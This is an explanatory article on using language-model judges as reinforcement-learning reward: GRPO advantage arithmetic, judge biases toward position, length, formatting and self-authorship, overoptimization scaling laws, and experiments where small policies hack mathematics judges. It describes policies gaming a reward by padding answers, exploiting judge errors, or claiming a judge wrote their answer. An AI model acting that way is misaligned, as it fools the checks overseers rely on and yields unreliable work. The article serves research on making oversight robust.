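# Biases and exploitability of language-model judges used as training reward

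## How a language model's verdict becomes a training reward

A large language model first learns to predict text. Later, reinforcement learning shifts it toward answers that earn a high score, called the reward. Originally, the scores came from human raters or from a scoring model trained to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF, or simply AI feedback), another language model, called the judge, supplies the reward. The model in training, whose answers the judge scores, is called the policy.

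*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. One prompt in the study asks for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change in order to succeed. The policy, an open model with eight billion parameters, writes eight answers. The judge, rather than a person, reads each answer alongside the prompt and returns a score from 0 to 9. Suppose the scores are 7, 5, 6, 4, 6, 8, 5 and 7. The training program then alters the policy's parameters slightly, so that text like the answer that scored 8 becomes more probable and text like the answer that scored 4 becomes less probable.

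The size of each change depends on the rest of the group. Liu and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which converts each score into an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean of the eight scores is 6 and their standard deviation is about 1.22. The answer with 8 therefore gets an advantage of +1.63, the answers with 7 get +0.82, the answers with 6 get zero, and the answer with 4 gets −1.63. GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in that answer, so a sentence that earned the high score gets the same advantage as the sentences around it. A positive advantage raises a token's probability and a negative one lowers it, within a limit on how far one update can go. Only differences within the group count, so a judge that added two points to every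 answer's score would produce the same advantages.

### Why a model supplies the reward

Some tasks need no judge because they are verifiable. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) defines a task as verifiable when its correctness can be measured against a definitive ground truth. For example, a program can compare the last line of a solution with an answer key, or run a piece of code. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that it is extremely hard to write a rule-based grader for open-ended work, such as an essay, which has no answer key. Older measures, which score an answer by its similarity to a reference text, do not work either. They found that GPT-4, then a leading model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This result did much to make judges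 credible, though nobody had optimized the answers in the study against the judge.

Even tasks that look checkable have parts that can't be checked. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a coding agent, which should write code that is maintainable and passes the tests. They add that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, far more than a human rater could read in time.

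Language-model judges are also much cheaper than human raters. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts one human preference label at a dollar or more and a label from a strong model at under a cent. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, over about 120 hours. Such a run needs at least 1.2 million verdicts, or nearly three a second. At Lambert's prices, human raters would cost more than a million dollars and a model roughly $12,000 at most. Judging still takes substantial computing power. When the judge reasoned before scoring, it occupied half of the machines in the run.

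*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) distinguishes two ways to use AI feedback to train a policy. In the first, a model labels answers in advance, and developers then train a reward model on the labels. The reward model is usually a language model with an added output that returns a single number. In the second, the judge scores the policy's answers directly during training, as in the essay example.

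Constitutional AI, the 2022 work in which Anthropic introduced the term RLAIF, took the reward-model route. According to Lambert, a model received a prompt, two answers marked (A) and (B), and written principles from a "constitution", and had to pick the answer that was better and closer to the principles. With early models, developers could check which letter had the higher probability. Now the model more commonly writes out its reasoning before choosing. The resulting preferences replaced human ones, and training otherwise went on as usual. On either route, the reward inherits the labelling model's systematic preferences.

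### Three ways of judging

Zheng and colleagues named three formats for a judge's verdict, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists those three as the common ones.

The simplest verdict is a score for one answer. A sample prompt in the *Guide* asks the judge to write out its reasoning and then give a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The judge reads each answer once, and GRPO can use the score directly. Zheng and colleagues warned that this format can miss small differences between answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes. GRPO removes any part of that shift shared by all the answers in a group, but it cannot recover differences the judge missed.

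In a comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt or declares a tie. This does not by itself give each answer a reward, so Liu and colleagues set an answer's reward to the share of comparisons it won against the other seven in its group. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size. On the same hardware, training with comparisons took roughly six times as long as training with scores.

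The judge can also mark an answer against a reference answer, giving either a yes or no or a graded score. This helps when a correct answer can be phrased in too many ways for a program to match. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten maths questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to reason step by step reduced this to 6, and giving it a reference answer reduced it to 3. GPT-4 misjudged the answers to one elementary problem even though it could solve that problem when asked separately. The test was tiny and the model is now old, but the weakness matters for training because the policy writes the text that can mislead the judge.

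### One wrong answer in eight

GRPO can give a single mistaken verdict a lot of weight. Suppose a judge returns 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", and all eight sampled answers to a hard maths problem are wrong. If the judge makes no errors, it returns eight zeros. Every reward then equals the mean, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

Now let the judge accept one of the wrong answers, perhaps because it closes with a confident claim to have checked the result. The group mean becomes 1/8, or 0.125. The standard deviation, in the form that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean), is √(1/8 × 7/8), or about 0.331. The two possible advantages are:

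accepted answer: (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65

each rejected answer: (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38

The wrong answer gets a larger advantage than the best essay did in the earlier example, and a larger one than a correct answer gets on an easier problem. If the judge accepts four of eight answers, each accepted answer gets +1, and if it accepts seven, each gets only +0.38. The only accepted answer in a group of G has an advantage of √(G − 1). *DeepSeekMath* reports sampling 64 answers per question, so the only accepted answer in such a group would have an advantage of about +7.9.

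This is useful when the lone acceptance is a rare true success, because the policy learns quickly from it. But the formula applies equally to a false acceptance, so the judge's false-positive rate, the share of bad answers it accepts, matters most on prompts that the policy cannot yet solve. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of bad answers and its errors are independent, about 15% of groups of eight bad answers will contain at least one false acceptance.

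### Quality, bias and noise

Random errors of this kind do limited damage. Different wrong answers slip through on different occasions, and over many updates the pushes largely cancel. An error that follows a pattern pushes the same way every time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make the distinction explicit by treating the judge's score as a sum:

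judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

True quality is how well the answer meets the real objective of the task. Bias is the judge's systematic preference for other features, such as length, flattery or self-praise. Noise is variation without a pattern. Lambert's rule of thumb for preference data is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't reduce bias, which is the kind of error that optimization can exploit.

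GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, so bias affects an answer's advantage only if it differs from the group's average bias. Suppose a judge favours answers that end with a blessing, and none of the eight answers in a group does. The preference then has no effect on the update, however strong it is. Training can exploit a bias only if the policy's own answers sometimes trigger it. When Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a judge, the policy failed to exploit them in two of eight settings, probably because it so rarely produced the favoured feature. If all eight answers contain the blessing, the preference again has no effect on the update, but by then the policy has learned to produce the blessing, and the judge's preference does not discourage it.

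A policy can exploit a judge's preference for long answers by writing more, but it cannot exploit a preference for whichever answer comes first in a comparison if the training program sets the order. The size of a bias in a test of the judge therefore does not reliably predict how much harm the bias will do in training.

Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting flaws in its measurement, without meeting the intended standard. Wang and colleagues define it formally as the average bias term growing during training while average true quality stays level or falls. Under this strict definition, a policy whose answers became both better and more flattering would not count as reward hacking until the answers stopped improving.

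Applying any such definition requires an estimate of true quality that doesn't come from the judge's own score. Experimenters use a gold check, a more trusted measure that they keep out of the training reward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained on maths problems with known answers, so they could compare the judge's verdicts with those answers. Liu and colleagues had no answer key for essays, so they used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which they call a gold-standard judge. An answer key is more reliable, because a large judge can share the weaknesses of a small one.

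### Overoptimization

The best-known measurements of what happens under continued training predate the wide use of judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to track true quality throughout training, but this would have taken too many human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against a proxy and recorded the gold model's score during training, without using it as reward.

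They measured progress by distance from the starting point. KL divergence expresses how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from their original values, and d is its square root. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score since the start of training, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Early on, the α term dominates and R rises. As d increases, the subtracted term grows faster than the α term, so R levels off and then falls. The proxy score rises throughout, roughly in proportion to d at large distances. R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the curve's slope is zero, and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. A policy trained that far would score no better than the untrained one on the gold model, despite a much higher proxy score.

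Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the decline began later and the peak was higher. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at about the same distance. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, worked no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, an explanation that bears directly on judges. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy goes on to write at lengths where more words no longer help. Such a systematic error can make true quality fall. If the proxy score were instead true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, selecting answers for a high proxy score would still raise true quality on average, though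 by less than the proxy score rose. If quality and noise varied equally, half of the rise in proxy score would be real.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported that the same formula fits training methods that use no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes about log M, moving the policy further brings no further gain and risks a decline. Doubling the useful K requires squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from a thousand to a million. The rule offers little help with a judge that developers only prompt, since there is no M to count.

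Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for policies that could actively manipulate the proxy, which theirs were too weak to do. But the same basic shape has appeared with current judges. In every set-up that Brown-Cohen and Kenton tried, a single policy trained directly on a judge's verdicts learned to hack the judge. The reward kept rising, while accuracy against the answer key peaked early and then fell. The judge was frozen, meaning that it was not updated while the policy trained against it. They suspect that a strongly optimized policy will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it.

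### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight methods aim to let a weaker overseer accurately supervise a more capable AI when the work is too long or too difficult for people to check. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current AI systems as the source of reward for the next generation, so a weaker model would judge a stronger one. Its verdicts would have to stay accurate while training pushed the stronger model, over millions of graded attempts, toward whatever scores well. Companies already use AI feedback to train commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude, which raises the question of whether that feedback is as robust as scalable oversight would require.

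## Preferences for answer order, length and the judge's own writing

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues named three biases that researchers still test for. A judge shows position bias when it favours an answer because of where it appears in the comparison. It shows verbosity bias when it favours a longer answer even though the extra length adds nothing. It shows self-preference, which Zheng and colleagues called self-enhancement bias, when it rates its own output, or that of related models, higher than the quality warrants.

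### The first tests

MT-Bench is a set of 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers, and showed every pair to each judge in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times on 65% of the pairs. On another 30% it chose whichever answer came first, and on 5% whichever came second. GPT-3.5 was consistent on 46.2% of the pairs. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent on only 23.8% and chose the first answer on 75%. Part of Claude-v1's bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". When the researchers changed the names in the prompt, its consistency rose to 56.2% and it favored the second answer instead.

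Zheng and colleagues cautioned that the test was hard because even people could not always tell the paired answers apart. However, such pairs are normal for a judge that supplies the reward in GRPO, because one model writes every answer in the group.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested verbosity bias by having GPT-4 reword the numbered lists in 23 answers, without adding information, and putting each reworded list in front of the original. A list of five points became a list of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two. All three judges declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so they could recognize a duplicate answer, but Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 usually missed duplication within an answer.

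The evidence on self-preference was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not determine from their data whether the bias existed.

### What judging in both orders removes

Their swap test for position bias can also correct for it. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.70 that answer X is better than answer Y when X comes first, and 0.40 when X comes second. Averaging the two removes the advantage of coming first and leaves 0.55, a slight preference for X. Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which an answer wins only if the judge picks it in both orders. Here the judge picks X once and Y once, so the result is a tie.

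Suppose that X gains a paragraph repeating what it has already said, and that the judge is biased toward longer answers. The two probabilities rise to 0.85 and 0.60, which average 0.725, and X wins in both orders. Swapping the order has removed the effect of position but not the effect of the padding. The verdict also looks more trustworthy than before because the two orders now agree.

The strict rule, which records a tie when a judge's verdict changes with the answer order, can also make judges less accurate. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested it with five judges on two sets of comparisons. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, where human raters often call a tie, the rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal, it lowered agreement for all five judges, including GPT-4o, which fell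 from 73.4% to 62.3%. The rule turned verdicts that were right in only one order into ties, which are always wrong on LLMBar. Better prompting avoided some of the loss. When Claude Sonnet 4 had to reason step by step and mark set criteria before choosing, its share of ties on MT-Bench fell from 32.8% to 12.5%, because its verdicts depended less on the order.

Judging each pair only once, in random order, takes less compute. In the unpadded example, X would then have an even chance of winning. If a judge chooses by position on 35% of pairs, as GPT-4 did in 2023, and is right on all the others, the better answer wins 82.5% of its comparisons. The reward still favors better answers, but it is noisier. Because the policy cannot choose its position, position bias mostly weakens the training signal.

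A fixed order can weaken the signal further. If the training program always puts the policy's answer ahead of a standard reference answer, a judge that favours the first slot may pass all eight answers in a group. The rewards are then equal, and GRPO makes no update.

### Position bias in current judges

The strongest recent models show little bias from answer order. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave 439 pairs of answers to seven language-model judges and told each to ignore the order. A judge may change its verdict when given the same prompt again, so they counted only the changes beyond that rate. Swapping the answers changed at most 6% of verdicts for the five judges released in 2026, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It changed 37% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o, the two older judges. All seven received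 the same instruction, so the instruction alone does not explain the improvement.

Weaker and cheaper models have improved less evenly. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench pairs in both orders and measured how far one slot's win rate was from 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.002 and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.004. GPT-5.4 was off by 0.083, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.125 and Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, by 0.192, so one slot won about 69% of its comparisons. Qwen 3 8B also had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, so a developer who tested it only by repeating the same prompts would have missed this bias and thought the judge excellent. These figures are for judges with their built-in reasoning switched off.

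This measure captures only a net preference for one position. A judge that sometimes picks an answer because it comes first, and equally often because it comes second, scores zero even though its verdicts are unstable. Norman and colleagues therefore also counted how often swapping the answers changed the verdict. The median among 16 judges was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate was 7.7% on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench.

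Measured position bias depends as much on the test as on the judge. Soumik tested five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, on pairs of identical answers and calls their position bias, at 0.04 or less, negligible. But even the judges of 2023 called such pairs ties. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest position bias of 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test. On SummEval, a benchmark of text summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs on which Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. It chose whichever summary came second on 794 of them, and whichever came first on one.

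Developers who need millions of verdicts have a reason to choose cheap judges. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text and cost about a thirty-seventh as much as a 2026 language-model judge. All eight had a position bias, and reversing the answer order changed up to 24 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. Averaging the results from both orders removed the bias but doubled the cost, and it changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. The researchers warn that counting changed verdicts understates the problem when the probability is used as the reward. On about a fifth of the prompts in the position test, the typical model kept its verdict while its probability moved by more than 0.10.

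Judges that score one answer at a time have no answers to swap, but their prompts still list the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) adapts the swap by rotating this list until each score has appeared equally often in each position. With a five-point scale, the judge then has to score each answer ten times, which would add a lot of compute to a training run.

### Telling useful detail from filler

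Length bias is harder to test for than order bias, because longer answers are often better. A judge that prefers them may be rewarding detail the reader needs rather than length itself. Padding tests separate these two explanations by adding length without adding content.

Soumik tested both padded and shortened answers. In 50 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded an answer to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. In another 25, the shorter text was a complete answer cut to roughly 40% of its length. A judge that simply favors length would choose the longer text in both sets, while one that assesses content would choose it only where the cut had removed something.

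All five judges passed the test with cut answers, choosing the complete one in 88% to 100% of cases. For padded answers, Soumik's score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the padded answer minus the share in which it preferred the original. Three judges favoured length, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured brevity. Claude's score of −0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs out of 50, so the evidence that it prefers brevity is much weaker than the evidence that the other three prefer length. Two of those three are Gemini models, and a Gemini model wrote the padding, so they may have partly preferred its style.

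Norman and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same five models. For all 21 judges, they found a correlation below 0.011 between the verdict and the difference in length between two ordinary answers. They suggested that verbosity bias had become a minor concern, at least under the single prompt they used.

| Judge | Net preference for padding | Correlation of length with verdict |
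|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The correlations do not show which judges prefer filler. Claude Sonnet 4 has the highest correlation of the five judges, but it is the only one that tends to prefer shorter answers in the padding test. For training, the padding test is more informative than the correlations because it measures how judges respond when a writer adds words only to make an answer longer.

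The newest judges appear to penalize padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. Lukassen and colleagues padded the worse answer in 500 pairs and the better answer in 500 more, because a judge that penalizes filler looks perfectly accurate when only the worse answer contains any. When the better answer was padded, all five of the 2026 judges changed their verdicts in at least 5 in 100 cases beyond chance, the threshold for counting as biased. Whether penalizing padding is a fault is debatable. The prompt told the judges to ignore length, but both answers in each pair were correct and differed mainly in clarity, which filler reduces.

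A judge that penalizes filler can still reward length. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a ranking 1.31 places better, even after adjustment for the judge, the question and the model that wrote the answer. Length may not have caused the improvement, because the longer answers may also have been more complete, which was one of the criteria. Still, training a policy on these rankings would encourage longer answers, provided that the extra text looked like substance.

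Formatting can be exploited in a similar way. Soumik found that four of his five judges strongly preferred Markdown text (with headings, bullet points and bold type) to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

### How a policy exploits length

The eight answers in a GRPO group vary in length, so a bias for or against length affects training from the first update. Suppose eight essays are equally good, but four are longer, and the judge gives the long ones 7 and the short ones 6. The mean is 6.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so every token of the long essays gets an advantage of +1 and every token of the short ones gets −1. As a result, the next group of essays will tend to be slightly longer.

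A weaker bias can affect training just as much. If the judge gave the long essays 6.1 and the short ones 6.0, the standard deviation would shrink to 0.05 and the advantages would still be +1 and −1. When the answers also differ in quality, the standard deviation is larger and such a small preference has little effect. As training goes on and the answers to a prompt become more alike, the differences in quality shrink and the bias determines more of the reward. Lukassen and colleagues saw a related pattern in typed decision models. In most of their tests, irrelevant cues overturned 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those with a probability above 0.9.

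### Correcting scores for length

One remedy is to estimate how much of a judge's preference comes from length and subtract it. The best-known version is for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length could change the benchmark's results. The baseline, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, has a 50% win rate against itself by definition. Its win rate rose to 64.3% when it was told to answer with as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise.

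Their correction fits a statistical model to the judge's past verdicts:

probability of a win = logistic(model + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model term represents the general quality of the model under test, and the instruction term represents how well it performs on a particular instruction. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict, and the tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. Setting the length term to zero and recalculating the probability gives the corrected win rate.

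Suppose a model's answers are as good as the baseline's but one standard deviation longer, and φ is 0.8. The other two terms are zero, and the length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.61, which raises the win rate from 50% to 65%.

After the correction, the GPT-4 Turbo baseline's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% under the same detailed and concise prompts. The correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human users' votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The metric could still be gamed somewhat, since asking Claude 2.1 for more detail raised its corrected win rate from 25.3% to 30.3%. The correction also created a new loophole, because a developer could cut off answers on instructions where the model did badly, and the regression would then attribute the losses to short length and adjust the model's score upward. Dubois and colleagues countered this with a weak penalty on large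 values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first and only the remainder to length.

The correction moved one GPT-4 version that wrote short answers up 20 places on the leaderboard, and the largest falls were among open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Dubois and colleagues note that this fits the hypothesis that open models had exploited the judge's preference for longer answers. This evidence is indirect because they compared finished models and did not observe any of them in training.

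Using the method inside a training run would raise further difficulties. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that estimating the effect of length requires both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval does not check for them. If a policy had learned to write only long answers, the regression would have no short ones to compare them with. The method also corrects only for features that someone thought to include, so a policy that gained nothing from length could still gain from using bullet points.

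### Separating self-preference from quality

A judge that ranks its own answers first may be right. In Ansari and colleagues' medical study, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the judges as a group also put Claude Opus 5 first by a wide margin. Four studies from 2026 dealt with this ambiguity in different ways, and their results do not all agree.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models favour their own answers over equally good ones. Two outside models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers of 20 models to 100 questions on a ten-point scale, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. Its bias score was the share of pairs in which it chose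 its own answer both times, minus the rate at which it consistently chose a designated answer when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a score of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against 42.2%, for a score of −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three showed no significant bias.

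The definition of equal quality is the weak point, because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the 0.25-point threshold between "equal" and "unequal". Three human experts agreed with the method's classification on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs. The baseline is also limited. It includes every pair of outside answers in both roles, so it mainly measures how consistent a judge's verdicts are. A judge that prefers bulleted lists and also writes them would still be counted as favouring itself.

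Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control group. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and recorded the probability that it voted for its own wrong answer over another model's correct one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a third model. If the judge favours itself, it should vote for its own mistakes more often than for other models' mistakes.

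On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the measured self-preference fell by about 99% on average across 11 judges, and only two kept a statistically significant excess. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, gave its own wrong answers a 28.3% chance of winning, but gave other models' wrong answers a slightly higher chance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of the 11 judges kept a significant excess, and Llama 3.3 70B's was 23.3 percentage points. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that post-training may have led the models to prefer certain ways of persuading. Across all their datasets, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared. The judges were mostly from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 generations, and the largest made few mistakes to study. Qwen2.5-72B's excess of 20 points on MATH500 was measured on only 20 wrong answers.

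Most of what earlier studies called self-preference was therefore poor judgment on questions the judge could not answer, rather than favouritism. This does not make the judges safer as a source of reward, because a vote for a wrong answer reinforces that answer regardless of which model wrote it.

Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each answer got from the model that wrote it with the average rank it got from the other seven. Every judge ranked the same text, so the answer's quality cancels out of the comparison. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The effect was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. The effect for Claude Opus 5 was 0.97 places, but the other judges already ranked its answers near second, so there was little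 room for a larger effect.

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. This can happen when a judge is strict with all answers but even stricter with those of other models. Because GRPO responds only to differences within a group, ranks are a better guide than scores to how such a judge would affect training. The study cannot show which judges were right because the planned physician review was incomplete. A model might also rank its own answers highly because it applies the same standards of good medicine when writing and judging.

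### Hidden and revealed authorship

Ansari and colleagues did not tell the judges in the medical study which model had written each answer. When they added the models' names on 200 of the questions, self-preference weakened slightly, by 0.09 places. When they removed the scoring criteria on a sample of 100 questions, self-preference was 1.26 places. The judges were apparently responding to something in the text, such as its style or way of reasoning.

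Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested whether models prefer their own selections when those contain none of their writing. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a common list of 200, repeated this 30 times, and then scored the selections on a seven-point scale. Each model's habits were recognizable enough that a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection half the time, compared with 10% by chance. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluding two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points. This fits the medical result if self-preference depends on how a model writes and not on what it would choose.

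They then attached labels, some of them false. A selection labelled "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points more than one labelled as another language model's work, regardless of who had made it. All ten judges favoured the selections labelled as their own. It is unclear why these labels raised scores when real names had slightly reduced self-preference in the medical study. The tasks differed, and a model may not connect a product name such as "GPT-5.6 Terra" with itself. In training, a developer can leave authorship out of the judge's prompt, but a policy could in principle claim in its answer that the judge wrote it.

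### When judge and policy are related

Preference leakage is a judge's bias toward related models, such as those from the same family or those trained on its output. In the medical study, judges ranked the two answers from their own family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each judge's own answer, so it does not show how much a judge favours the other model in its family.

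All four self-preference studies tested judges on finished answers and trained no policy against them. They show that some judges prefer their own writing, but they don't measure what a policy would gain from that preference. Under GRPO, favouritism toward an author would probably matter less than one might expect. All eight answers in a group come from the same policy, so a bonus for authorship goes to each of them and cancels out.

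Resemblance to the judge's writing does vary within a group. According to Ansari and colleagues, Wataoka and colleagues found that judges rate low-perplexity text (text that a model finds predictable) more highly than people do. If so, a policy trained by a judge from another family would drift toward that judge's style. A policy that judges itself would be rewarded for its most typical phrasing, which would reinforce its existing habits.

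A judge's favouritism toward its own model family can have its full effect when the judge compares answers from different models and a reward model learns from its labels. Authorship then varies within each pair, so the reward model can learn to prefer that family's answers. For such comparisons, Yang and colleagues reduced the measured bias by 31.5% on average by having the judge choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then counting the five votes.

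Shared ignorance may be the greater danger when a model rewards itself. On MMLU questions it had answered wrongly, Qwen2.5-32B gave its own answers a 67.6% chance of beating correct ones. Roytburg and colleagues estimate from a control that it would have given other models' wrong answers about a 50% chance. A copy of the policy is therefore an unreliable judge on the prompts where the policy most needs correction. On those prompts, GRPO also gives a wrong answer its largest advantage when it is the only answer in its group that the judge accepts. A judge from another model family helps to the extent that it fails on different questions.

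## Mathematics answers marked by small judges

Researchers can find a judge's mistakes by testing it on finished answers, but to learn what a policy does with those mistakes, they have to train one against the judge and compare the judge's verdicts with a gold check. This comparison is easy in mathematics, because a program can check the last number in a solution against an answer key. If the judge accepts more and more answers while the share of correct ones stays level, the policy is exploiting the judge's mistakes.

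The arrangement is artificial, because anyone with an answer key would simply train on it, as Kenton and colleagues point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which also uses mathematics. The problems stand in for work that has no key, such as open-ended research or summaries of very long documents. Many of the experiments use GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, because small models can solve some of them but get many wrong.

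### Rising acceptance without rising accuracy

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Both were first trained on 2,000 worked solutions. On 200 held-out problems, the smaller policy's single most likely answer was right 33% of the time and the larger one's 61%. The judges were eight frozen models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge received the problem and the policy's solution, but no reference answer, and judged whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No". Each training step used GRPO on eight solutions to each of eight problems, and runs lasted 150 to 250 steps. Wang tested twelve combinations of policy and judge, running each two to four times.

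The table gives the change from the start of training to step 150 for eight of the twelve.

| Policy | Judge | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.33 → 0.30 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
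| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.61 → 0.43 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.61 |

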